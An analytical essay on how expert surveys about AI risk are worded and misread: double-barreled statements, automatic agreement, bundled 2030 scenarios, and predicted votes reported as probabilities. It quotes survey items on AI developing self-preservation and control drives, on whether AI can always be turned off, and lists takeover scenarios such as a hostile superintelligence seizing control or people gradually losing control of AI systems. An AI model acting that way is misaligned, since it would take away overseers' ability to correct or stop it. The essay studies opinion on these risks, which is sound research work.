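New Scientist reported in September 2022 that a third of scientists working on AI say it could cause a global disaster. That version leaves out the comparison to nuclear war, the limit to this century and the reference to decisions made by AI. It also presents a sample of language researchers, mostly academics and mostly in the United States, as AI scientists in general. The paper itself drops the word "plausible" in its label for the item, "AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe", though respondents never saw that label. A later passage describes the 36% as having "worries about catastrophic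 outcomes", although people can find something plausible without worrying about it.

### Is 36% too low?

The item drew a lot of criticism in the survey's comment boxes. Some respondents thought "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder. Others considered the item loaded because it described AI as making decisions. They argued that people choose the training data, design, tests and uses of every system.

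Michael and colleagues infer from the first complaint that 36% underestimates the share of respondents who are "seriously concerned about negative impacts of AI systems". Part of this is right. Lowering a severity threshold cannot reduce agreement among consistent respondents, so a milder statement would probably have won over more than 36%. But serious concern is a different quantity from finding a catastrophe plausible, and two groups separate them:

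share seriously concerned = 36% − those who agreed without serious concern + those seriously concerned who disagreed

The comments show that the last group exists but don't show how large the other one is, and several features of the item could make that other group large. Because the item says only "plausible" and "could", a researcher who puts the chance at one in a thousand can agree and give the risk no further thought. The 36% also includes weak agreement, which the instructions told people to choose even if they leaned only slightly that way. Acquiescence may inflate the figure further. If 10% of respondents agreed automatically, for example, genuine agreement among the rest would be about 29%.

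In the metasurvey, 23% of respondents agreed both that such a catastrophe is plausible and that future research in their field will be good for the world on balance. Most of the 36% who called the catastrophe plausible therefore expect more good than harm. Michael and colleagues suggest that these respondents may see benefits large enough to outweigh a threat to civilisation. They may equally have meant that the threat is real but remote. Extreme wording lowers the 36% figure, while weak verbs and acquiescence raise it, and the survey doesn't show which effect is larger.

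Some respondents may agree with a statement to show which camp they belong to rather than to express a forecast. Michael and colleagues therefore think it reasonable to read answers to their survey as something between beliefs and signals. A statement that compares AI to nuclear war is easy to use as such a signal.

### The option to reject the question

The instructions reserved the answer "question is ill-posed" for people who rejected the distinction between agreeing and disagreeing, or who found no coherent interpretation of the statement. A researcher who understands the statement but thinks software never decides anything meets neither condition and will probably disagree instead. The data then show the same answer for this researcher as for someone who is confident that AI will be safe.

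Respondents rarely used the option to mark a question as ill-posed, even when they were unhappy with it. Many complained that the survey did not define "understand" in its statements about whether language models understand language, but only 3–5% marked any of those statements as ill-posed.

The "ill-posed" option also affects the headline percentage. Michael and colleagues exclude everyone who called a statement ill-posed or otherwise didn't take a side. These answers made up less than 20% of responses to every statement, so 36% of those who took a side is between 29% and 36% of all respondents. If the people who dispute AI "decisions" did choose "ill-posed", excluding them raised the reported agreement.

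### Dates and policies in the same survey

Two statements in the metasurvey show how to separate an event from its date. Both predict an "NLP winter", in which funding and jobs fall by at least half from their peak, and they differ only in the deadline. Agreement was 30% with a 10-year deadline and 62% with a 30-year deadline, so about a third of respondents expect a collapse within 30 years but not within 10. The catastrophe statement had a single distant deadline, so responses to it don't distinguish people who fear a catastrophe in the next decade from people who fear one in the 2090s.

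The statement that governments should regulate "the development and deployment of NLP systems" joins two policies, and 41% of respondents agreed with it. Michael and colleagues meant it as the weak claim that there should be any regulation at all, and they read the result as general scepticism about regulation. But respondents commented that their answer depended on whether the statement meant development or deployment, and on whether general laws about privacy or energy use counted. Someone who wants strict rules for products and none for research has good reason to disagree, even though they support more regulation than the weak claim requires. So the 59% who disagreed can't all be sceptical of regulation in general.

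They also recommend splitting the item on whether it is inherently unethical to build systems that predict people's emotions, gender identity or sexual orientation. Respondents objected that emotions are temporary, unlike gender identity and sexual orientation. Six rounds of pilot testing with about 26 people had not removed these problems.

### A forecast and a priority in one sentence

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

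| Statement | Agreed | Mean | What could divide people who give the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | 42% | 2.98 | The date, or how much it matters |
| Some AIs, now or later, may be moral patients whose welfare matters | 57% | 3.34 | Present systems, or only future ones |
| "Existing ML paradigms can produce AGI" | 27% | 2.54 | How much can change before a paradigm is new |
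| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% | 3.06 | All future AIs, or most |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% | 3.13 | Overstated by whom |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 2.76 | Always, or usually |
| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% | 3.39 | Which drive, and how advanced |
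| "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time" | 17% | 2.17 | Delay, waste, or how often |
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% | 3.92 | Which risks, and how much concern |

The first statement joins a forecast to a priority. It says that AGI is far away, that it isn't worth worrying about, and that the distance is the reason. Four kinds of respondent have to fit their views into it:

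| | Worth worrying about | Not worth worrying about |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | Disagree | Disagree |
| AGI is far away | Disagree | Agree, if distance is the reason |

A researcher who expects AGI in three years has to disagree with the statement, whether they think AGI will be harmless or lethal. Even the bottom right-hand cell is mixed, because people may think distant AGI isn't worth worrying about for some other reason, such as confidence that engineers will be able to control it. The statement would also be a poor way to track opinion over time, because agreement should fall as AGI comes to seem nearer, even if nobody changes their mind about its dangers.

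The statement about safety work is double-barreled because it claims both that the work slows progress and that it wastes time. An engineer who believes that safety testing delays releases but is well worth the delay should disagree, and will then count towards what Field calls a strong consensus that safety work does not slow progress. No future machine could disprove the statement about drives, because "sufficiently advanced" has no upper limit and a believer can always imagine a more advanced system.

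If everyone answered both statements, at least 20% of the sample must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them, because 43% and 77% add up to 120%. These two views are compatible. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and someone who puts it at 10% can consider his estimate overstated and still be very concerned. But acquiescence would also produce this overlap, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell how much comes from each source.

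How Field wrote the statements helps explain their form. Field transcribed 42 interviews in which AI experts had responded to arguments about existential risk, used the language model Claude to extract their main objections, and turned the nine most common into statements. People naturally give a conclusion and its reason together in conversation. "It's too far off to worry about" works as a reply to an argument, but a survey would need at least two questions to cover it.

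### What mixing positive and negative statements achieves

Field deliberately included statements on both sides of the debate. At least five of the nine support the sceptics, including those on turning AI off and on overstated risks. The statements on emerging drives and on researchers' duty to be concerned support the other side.

This mixture helps with comparisons between groups. On average, AI safety researchers rated "overstated" at 1.57, while academics rated it at 3.27. Safety researchers agreed more than academics that researchers should be concerned, with averages of 4.71 and 3.95. A group that agreed more with everything would have scored higher on both statements, so automatic agreement can't fully explain the differences. The sample had only about ten safety researchers, but the gap on "overstated" is large.

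The mixture of statements does much less to protect the individual percentages from automatic agreement. Such agreement would raise both the 42% who think AGI is too distant to worry about and the 77% who want researchers to be concerned, and averaging across statements doesn't correct either figure. Nobody can estimate the size of the effect from these data, because Field didn't give a random half of the sample an opposite statement, such as "AGI is close enough to be worth worrying about".

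### Recommendations that few experts would oppose

In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. They invited 92 people, and 51 responded. On average, respondents agreed with every statement. Agreement reached 98% for several statements, including that the companies should assess risks before releasing a model and that they should commission outside audits.

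The main problem is that the statements recommend precautions without mentioning their drawbacks. One expert may agree with audits because they are cheap and harmless, while another would delay a product by a year to get them. Acquiescence matters less, because it adds little to opinions that nearly everybody holds. Agreement this close to 100% is good evidence that experts do not object to the measures, which is useful to a regulator who expects resistance. But it doesn't measure how strongly anyone wants them, and it gives little indication of which of the 50 should come first.

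Dreksler later led a survey that made better use of the same answer format. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 582 AI researchers answered questions about AI that can perceive and feel from its own point of view. The survey had separate statements about safeguards now, safeguards later, building such systems, and avoiding them. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

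| What AI developers should do | Mean | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put safeguards in place now | 0.79 | 68% | 20% |
| Put safeguards in place once such systems exist or soon will | 0.16 | 50% | 39% |
| Never put safeguards in place | −1.17 | 11% | 77% |
| Actively try to build such systems | 0.06 | 41% | 33% |
| Actively try to avoid building them | −0.38 | 27% | 52% |
| Never build them | −0.70 | 17% | 59% |

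If the survey had included only the statement about avoiding such systems, its 52% disagreement could have led to a headline about researchers who want conscious machines. But the mean response to the statement about trying to build them was almost exactly neutral, so evidently many researchers want developers neither to pursue such systems nor to avoid them. The last two rows also show a difference of degree, since more people want developers to avoid such systems than want to rule them out permanently.

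The pairs on timing are harder to interpret. A researcher who wants safeguards now may reject "once such systems exist" as too late, or accept it because safeguards will be needed then too. The mean of 0.16 therefore probably understates support for having safeguards in the future. The statements on government regulation had the same problem. 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate, even though the means of −0.09 for regulating now and −0.10 for regulating once such systems exist or soon will might suggest indifference. One question with the options "now", "once such systems exist" and "never" would have let each person give a single clear answer.

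Dreksler and colleagues also point out that the statement about immediate safeguards doesn't specify the risks or who would bear them. Some of the 68% may want to protect people from AI systems, while others may be concerned about people mistreating those systems. Each respondent saw a random seven of the fourteen statements on governance and risk, so relatively few people answered any given pair. This makes it harder to study how a person's answers to different statements are related.

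### Forced choices for policy experts

Forced-choice questions, in which respondents pick or rank options, avoid automatic agreement. But the options can still combine several claims, and people reporting the results can combine even more. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed foreign-policy experts between April and June 2026 and received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Readers can compare the questions in its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, with the conclusions that Brandt and Segal drew from the answers in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*.

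| Published conclusion | What respondents answered |
|---|---|
| More than 70% consider a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change | How far each of seven events would shift their forecasts if it happened within three years |
| Almost 70% believe frontier AI labs will be the most powerful non-state actors | Which type of non-state actor would gain most leverage from AI, with "Frontier AI labs and large technology firms" as one option |
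| 64% think the Global South can benefit only if developers build AI in a fundamentally different way | The single most likely route to development, if new ones emerge, with cheap and accessible AI as the closest option |

The first conclusion confuses a conditional judgement with a forecast. Respondents said what an accident would do to international governance, but CFR didn't ask how likely an accident was. An expert can believe both that an accident would transform governance and that one will probably never happen. Brandt and Segal describe the answers correctly in their account of the full results, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, and report more than 70% for a binding international treaty too. By the shorter article's reasoning, a treaty would also have been a "most likely trigger".

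In the second row, gaining the most leverage has become having the most power, and the technology firms are no longer mentioned. A respondent who had Amazon or Microsoft in mind is therefore counted as believing in the power of frontier labs. The gap is largest in the third row, where the most likely route has become a necessary condition, and none of the four options mentioned how developers build AI.

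CFR also used sliders from 0 to 100, with a description at each end. One ran from two or three actors able to build the most advanced AI to dozens. Brandt and Segal report that 46% expect two or three such actors and 54% expect dozens, but these are the shares of respondents who answered on either side of 50. Someone who expects eight actors has no clear place to put the slider. In another question in the same survey, five or more actors count as "genuine multipolarity". Only 10% answered between 40 and 60, so opinion seems divided, but the answers don't show that each half expects the situation described at its end of the slider.

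The other slider, on international governance, had a demanding option at one end, with common rules, all major countries following them, and a way to enforce them. More than 80% of respondents placed the world of 2035 nearer the opposite end, where each major country has its own competing framework. Brandt and Segal put this under the heading "Experts Agree That Governance Is Failing". But the respondents had judged how unified governance would be, not how well it would work, and someone might expect several national systems that all do a decent job.

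Other parts of the questionnaire separate claims well. Experts rate how likely it is, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", that a binding treaty with verification will be in force by 2035. The item has several conditions, but they describe one recognisable kind of treaty, which CFR compares to the international inspection of nuclear programmes. A separate question asks who would probably have driven such an agreement if one emerges. Experts who doubt there will ever be a treaty can answer both without contradicting themselves.

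The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) similarly separated two questions about risk, asking respondents to estimate the risk of a catastrophe and to give the level of risk they would accept (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*). Among those who answered both, 61% gave an estimate at or above their acceptable level. Asking two questions is much more informative than asking whether respondents agree with a statement such as "the risk from AI is unacceptably high", because it keeps the forecast apart from the value judgement. But the report later says that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their threshold, which is a stronger claim. The 61% includes anyone who estimates 5% and accepts 5%, even though they consider that level of risk acceptable. Such ties may be common, since people tend to answer in round numbers.

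### Slowing or stopping

The shares for two options can be added together when each person could choose only one. In CFR's survey, Brandt and Segal report that 68% expect the gains from AI to go mainly to advanced economies or to a small number of private actors. These were separate options, so the total is meaningful, but readers can't tell from it how many people chose each.

The majority that Sandle reported for "slowing or stopping" frontier development has the same limitation. It could consist of 50% who want to slow down and 5% who want to stop, or the reverse. Slowing down could mean longer testing before each release, while stopping would close the main business of several large companies. The public appears to distinguish between the two, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September 2026 that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

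The combined figure still has a clear meaning as a threshold. Because stopping is the extreme case of slowing, the figure counts everyone who wants development to go at least somewhat slower than it does now, but it can't support a headline about a ban. Field came closer to separating the policies by asking when to build AGI, with four possible answers: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. The last answer has a small fault, because it refers to "more powerful and more general systems" while the first refers to AGI. A researcher who wants rapid progress on ordinary AI but no AGI could choose either one.

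## Scenario descriptions put to experts

Some surveys describe a whole future over several paragraphs and ask experts how likely it is, or how closely they expect the world to resemble it. The longer the description, the more claims a respondent has to accept or reject together.

### Three versions of 2030

In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues print them in full. Each combines claims about science, software, writing, music, holiday planning, driving, household robots and factories. A shortened version of some of them follows.

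| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Rapid improvements in solar cells or fusion parts, but no revolutions | Years of research done in days, weeks or months |
| Freelance software work | About half of eight-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can do better |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept and edit as usual | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
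| Driving | No car that can go everywhere a human driver can | Such cars exist | They are also 99.9% safer than cars with human drivers |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do this in any American home as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

Panelists were told to consider what AI could do, not how widely people used it. A capability counted if AI could do the task for no more than a suitable professional's 2025 salary and, in most cases, at least as reliably. Panelists were also told that progress might be slow in some areas and fast in others, and to choose the scenario that fitted best "in sum".

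The experts predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as "best matching" the general level of AI progress, rather than choosing one themselves. The institute plans to have the panel make that choice in December 2030 and compare the votes with the predictions. On average, the experts predicted 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, leaving 49% for moderate.

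Soon after the results came out in November 2025, critics objected to the content of the slow scenario and to the way the report turned predicted votes into probabilities.

### A slow scenario with a lot of progress in it

The slow scenario, the lowest option, already assumed much more capable AI than existed at the time. In August 2025, the research group METR's measurements showed that the best model could complete software tasks that take a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeding half the time. The slow scenario had AI doing about half of all eight-hour freelance jobs, which are roughly three and a half times as long, and making songs as good as a major label's releases. It also had robots unloading dishwashers in people's homes. One critic put the chance of all this by 2030 well below 1 in 1,000 and complained that panelists who agreed had no option to choose.

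The "best matching" rule partly addresses this complaint. Someone who expects no progress at all should predict votes for the slow scenario, because it is the nearest of the three. But then the 28% covers everything from a complete standstill to a world about halfway between the slow and moderate descriptions. Murphy and colleagues originally summarised it as the chance that progress will "plateau at close-to-current levels", which describes only the bottom of that range.

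One of the report's authors replied that the question wasn't meant to capture extreme possibilities, and that some respondents had the opposite complaint, because they thought the slow scenario had already arrived. One reader thought the same description almost impossible within five years, so that reader and these respondents can't have had the same thing in mind. The percentages alone don't show how many panelists held either view.

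The choice of options may also have influenced the predictions. Panelists who saw three scenarios, all with substantial progress, could reasonably infer that the survey's designers considered this the plausible range. Partition dependence adds a smaller effect. If an even split across the options gets a quarter of the weight in each answer, as it seemed to among the decision analysts, a fourth option called "little change since 2025" would get about 6% (a quarter of 25%) even from people who thought it impossible. Giving this option to a random half of the panel would show how much leaving it out matters.

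### How the slow scenario looks in late 2026

The parts of the slow scenario are coming true at very different times, and the software part came early. In May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could do software tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success, a stricter standard than 50%. By the end of the year, the leading models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR's tasks are probably tidier than real freelance jobs, where the client may not know what they want, but it would be hard to argue that the software part is still years away.

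Unlike the parts about software and robots, the research part of the slow scenario sets a limit on what AI can do. AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. Further progress can only make this part false, while it makes the other two come true. The description also doesn't specify how many exceptions "rarely" allows, or whether a run of breakthroughs in a single field would exceed the limit.

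Progress on household robots looks much slower. In December 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the first reliable, general household robot would arrive in mid-2032. That is more than a year after the slow scenario's deadline, although the forecast is for a somewhat more capable robot than the scenario describes.

Suppose that by December 2030 software and scientific research match the rapid scenario, while driving and robots match the slow one. A panelist who gives the four areas equal weight will vote for "moderate", the only description that is wrong about every area. A panelist who cares mostly about science will vote for "rapid". The vote will depend on how panelists weigh the areas as well as on what AI can do, so anyone predicting it in 2025 had to guess those weights too.

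### Predicted votes reported as probabilities

Panelists had predicted a share of votes, but the original report treated it as a probability. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of a world closest to the rapid scenario. The two numbers can differ widely. For example, a candidate who expects 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

An invented panelist, Gita, shows how the numbers can differ. Gita thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to recognise it and vote for "rapid". If it doesn't, she expects 10% to vote for "rapid" anyway.

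expected share of votes = 0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 10% = 24%

Gita could defend three answers. Her probability of rapid progress is 20%. The most likely result of the vote is 10%, because progress probably won't be rapid, and her expected value for the vote is 24%. The panel's scoring rule for this kind of estimate penalises the square of the error, so 24% is the best answer.

Another invented panelist, Hugo, is certain that the panel will split the same way whatever happens, with 24% for "rapid". Hugo and Gita give the same answer, but Gita thinks "rapid" has a one in five chance of winning the vote, while Hugo thinks it has none.

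A predicted share is a probability in one sense. If Gita expects that, on average, 24% of panelists will vote for "rapid", she gives a 24% chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will do so. But few readers would have taken the report's figure to mean that.

It isn't clear whether the panelists answered with probabilities or vote shares. At least one superforecaster later said they had misread the question. This is easy to do, because the question comes before the scenarios, which take up most of the three and a half pages. The data can't reveal the misreading, since probabilities and vote shares both add up to 100%. The institute dropped a different question, on AI in schools, after finding that forecasters had understood it in opposite ways despite extensive vetting.

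### The institute's defence and correction

The scenario question has some advantages. More scenarios would have covered more possibilities, but they would also have taken longer to read, and tired respondents give worse answers. The institute had tried versions with a section on current AI and decided against the extra length. It could also score the predictions in 2030 by counting votes, which it couldn't do with opinions about whether progress "is rapid". The researchers also pointed out that the question was one of 18, most of them about concrete quantities such as electricity use, so the report's main findings didn't depend on it.

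That last point is fair, but the report featured the 23% prominently as evidence that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. The comparison would be loose even if the figure were a true probability, because the rapid scenario includes so much. It includes robots that repair pipes, for example, which an executive who expects AI to outdo human researchers at desk work by 2027 has not predicted.

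The institute accepted the criticism about votes and corrected the report and its public announcement by early December 2025. The text now describes the average expert as predicting that 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. This fixes the description of the question, but it can't establish what each respondent meant. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* had presented the figure as what experts "gave the tech leaders' timeline of rapid progress".

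In the spring of 2026 the institute used the panel's future opinion more clearly, by asking for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%, which is a true probability because a majority will either agree by then or not.

Another broad question on the panel uses the Technological Richter Scale instead of a bundle of capabilities. The statistician Nate Silver devised the scale to rank inventions by their impact, from a leading brand of windscreen wiper (level 5) to the rise of humans (level 10). Panelists give the probability that AI will reach each level by 2040. The levels don't overlap, so their probabilities can be added. Experts gave levels 9 and 10 a combined average of 32% in 2025 and 35% in 2026. But the scale measures only the size of the impact. AI curing every disease and AI killing everyone could both be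 level 10, so the result can't be used to measure hope or fear.

### Scenarios as assumptions in later surveys

A survey of economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, reused the three scenarios with a better question. For each scenario, respondents gave the probability that most experts on a panel meeting at the end of 2030 would choose it. The instructions reminded them to allow for uncertainty about AI itself and about how far the experts would disagree.

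The median economist gave the rapid scenario 10%, and the median AI specialist gave it 15%. In February 2026, the institute's standing panel answered a shorter version of this survey, with medians of 20% for economists and 23% for AI specialists in industry and policy. The samples or the dates might plausibly explain the difference. The economists' survey also showed respondents the standing panel's earlier averages, including 22.3% for "rapid". These averages were predicted votes, not probabilities, so they were a poor guide to the answer, although the economists evidently didn't just copy them.

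The new survey also asked respondents to divide 100 points among research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics, according to how much progress in each would matter to the economy. Researchers can at least use these weights to check whether two people who disagree about the scenarios care about different capabilities.

Its main use for the scenarios was as assumptions. Economists forecast annual American growth up to 2030 with no assumption about AI, and then again under each scenario. The median forecasts were 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. These answers allow a check on consistency, because the forecast without assumptions should be the average of the other three, weighted by the probability of each scenario. Using the medians of 40%, 50% and 10%:

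0.40 × 2.0% + 0.50 × 2.6% + 0.10 × 3.3% ≈ 2.4%

The economists' median forecast without assumptions was 2.5%. Combining medians like this is imprecise, and individual economists may have been much less consistent, but as a group they seem to have treated the scenarios as intended.

The growth forecast covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. Respondents therefore had to forecast growth for a period that ends almost a year before the scenario they were given. This mismatch may have made the scenarios look less important for growth than they are.

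Some of the survey's other answer choices also combined separate claims. Respondents chose which of three views on inequality was closest to their own: AI's effects would be modest and "manageable within existing policy frameworks"; AI would significantly increase inequality without major policy intervention; or AI would transform economic relationships and perhaps let a few owners take most of the gains. An economist who expects large effects that existing taxes can handle would find no good match, nor would one who expects AI to reduce inequality a lot.

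The standing panel has since estimated the probability of catastrophe conditional on the scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities for a global catastrophe caused by AI.

| By | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
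|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute reports a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The rapid-progress scenario combines several capabilities, so the table doesn't show which of them worry the experts. Automated laboratories might account for nearly all of the extra risk and household robots for none. A government would need to know how much each capability adds to the risk before deciding which to restrict.

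The slow column has become harder to interpret as AI has improved. When experts answered in May and June 2026, "suppose progress is slow" was still a reasonable assumption, but AI has since caught up with the software part of the slow scenario. Once AI moves well past that level, respondents will have to either imagine that progress reverses or ignore part of the description. Experts who choose differently will be making forecasts for different scenarios.

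The cause of the catastrophe was also open to interpretation. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for one caused by AI. Experts who attributed most of the risk to AI wrote that AI is becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated wars and pandemics as separate dangers. If a future war involves AI as past wars involved radio, the two groups might expect the same war but disagree about whether AI caused it.

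The same set of questions yielded an estimate of 62% for the chance of a "major AI-driven harm event" by 2050, defined as one that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage. A bad coach crash could kill 50 people, while only the costliest natural disasters cause $100 billion in damage. Anyone quoting the 62% should give the thresholds, because "major harm" suggests something much larger than 50 deaths.

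The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts of a ten-year rise in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases. The original rapid scenario mentions "bespoke cancer cures" as an example of what AI researchers can create. An expert who assumes that scenario and then forecasts better health is partly repeating the assumption. The same description would be less of a problem in a question on another topic, such as cybercrime.

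### What a rating of concern measures

A much shorter scenario can still combine several judgements if the answer scale does. For AI Impacts, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to rate their concern about eleven scenarios, from none to extreme. They found that 86% chose substantial or extreme concern for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes. The figure was 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% both for dangerous groups making tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations.

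Each rating combines likelihood and severity, in proportions that vary by scenario. Deepfakes already exist, so respondents hardly need to consider whether AI will make false information easy to spread, and their ratings mostly reflect how much harm it does. For engineered viruses, respondents have to weigh a terrible outcome against considerable doubt about whether it will happen. The 13-point gap between the two scenarios therefore doesn't mean that researchers consider deepfakes worse than a pandemic.

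Several of the scenarios also describe one event causing another. In one, nearly all work is automated and most people lose their economic power as a result. Respondents give a single rating for the whole scenario, so a researcher who is sure about the automation but expects governments to share out the proceeds might choose "a little" concern, and so might a researcher who expects no such automation.

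Asking experts to rate each aspect of a scenario separately avoids double-barreled questions. The 2026 study of 272 experts that the University of Queensland publicised used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's results before they answer again. The experts rated severity, likelihood and vulnerability separately. Their rankings differ from their list of "top concerns", which is evidence that concern isn't just another name for severity or likelihood. Because Delphi participants see each other's answers, their final agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who answered alone.

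Multiplying separate ratings of likelihood and severity doesn't necessarily give a measure of risk. Suppose AI-assisted fraud is 90% likely and would do 10 units of harm, while an AI-assisted pandemic is 1% likely and would do 10,000 units. The expected harm is 9 units for fraud and 100 for the pandemic. On five-point scales, an expert might rate fraud 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity, and the pandemic 1 and 5. Multiplying the ratings gives 10 for fraud and 5 for the pandemic, which reverses the order. The top of a severity scale has to cover everything from a very bad year to the end of civilisation, so the ratings lose most of the difference in harm.

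Philipp Brauner and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate 71 very short statements about what AI might do, with separate scales for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts considered the developments more likely and less risky than the public did. The separate scales also allowed Brauner and colleagues to estimate how people weighed risk against benefit, which a single rating of concern could not have shown. In forming an overall judgement, the public gave risk about half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it about a third as much.

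Such short statements leave respondents to fill in the details. Those who read only that AI "creates new jobs" (an invented example) must decide how many jobs, for whom, and whether the old ones disappear. Although the statement makes only one claim, respondents may add others. An expert who imagines highly paid engineers and a member of the public who imagines people labelling images for very low pay will rate the benefit differently without disagreeing about anything. Long scenarios specify more of these details, but may include some that the respondent rejects. A short statement with one or two definitions is probably the best compromise for most purposes.

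### Two surveys of AI safety researchers

Two surveys from 2021 suggest that expertise in a risk gives people only limited help in answering complicated questions about it.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on AI safety, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risk from AI, and 44 replied. Both asked how likely it is that the overall value of the future will be "drastically less than it could have been". One question attributed this to humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and the other to AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

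Some respondents objected to the wording, which is ambiguous. It defines the outcome by comparison with the best future that could have happened, so what counts as a drastic loss depends on how good that future would be. Someone who thinks humanity could fill the galaxy with happy people might count a peaceful, prosperous Earth as a drastic loss, while someone with more modest hopes might count only a disaster. These two respondents could give very different probabilities even if they expect exactly the same future.

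The question about research also requires respondents to judge what would have happened if more research had been done. If AI destroys civilisation and no amount of research could have prevented it, the cause wasn't a lack of research, so a respondent who expects this should give a low answer. The same applies to a respondent who expects researchers to find a solution that companies don't bother to use. A low answer could therefore come from someone who expects AI to go well, someone who thinks research can't prevent disaster, or someone who doubts that companies would use the results.

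The two slashes in the other question allow four readings. These can differ in meaning, because an AI can do what its owners asked for without doing what they intended. The wording also excludes harm from AI that does what the person deploying it wanted. For example, if a dictator uses obedient AI to rule the world forever, the future may lose most of its value, but the question doesn't cover that outcome.

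These questions concern a loss of value with a particular cause, so the answers can't be compared with AI Impacts' 5% as if safety researchers and other AI researchers had answered the same question. The safety researchers were probably more worried. But the wording alone could produce a sizeable difference between the surveys, because a future can lose most of its potential without extinction or disempowerment.

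Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers about the form a disaster might take. They invited 135 and received 75 replies. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and a remainder for anything else:

- a single superintelligent system with hostile goals quickly takes over
- many AI systems gradually gain influence, and people eventually lose control of them
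- AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, and society slowly loses sight of what it values
- developments in AI lead to a devastating war
- somebody deliberately misuses AI

The researchers disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and many were unsure of their own estimates. On average, they spread probability fairly widely across the scenarios and left a substantial share for "other". In the experiments on lists of causes, people usually gave too little probability to unlisted causes, so the large share for "other" here is good evidence that the list of scenarios was incomplete.

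The scenarios weren't mutually exclusive, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. A war could lead an army to hand over decisions to AI systems that then gain influence and escape control. Suppose a respondent believes that 50% of AI catastrophes would involve a war and 50% would involve AI systems gradually gaining influence, with 20% involving both and 20% neither. The answers have to add up to 100%, so this person must decide how to divide the overlap between the two scenarios.

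| Where the overlap goes | War | Gradual influence | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to war | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Split evenly | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| All to gradual influence | 30% | 50% | 20% |

All three rows express the same belief, but war looks like the leading danger in the first and a secondary one in the last. Some of the disagreement among the 75 researchers may only reflect how they classified overlapping cases. A rule for these cases, such as classifying each catastrophe by what started it, would remove the arbitrary choice, but respondents would then have to agree on where a catastrophe starts.

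## Open answers, interviews and question testing

Open questions let respondents give answers that the survey's designers didn't think of. University College London's survey of AI researchers included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which received 3,718 answers in June and July 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues classed 3.4% of the answers as existential risk, compared with 10.6% as malicious use, 9.9% as misuse and 8.8% as misinformation.

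### A foremost worry and a probability

This 3% and the AI Impacts median of 5% can both be right, because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is the probability given by the median respondent. Two invented groups of 100 researchers show how far apart these two kinds of figures can be.

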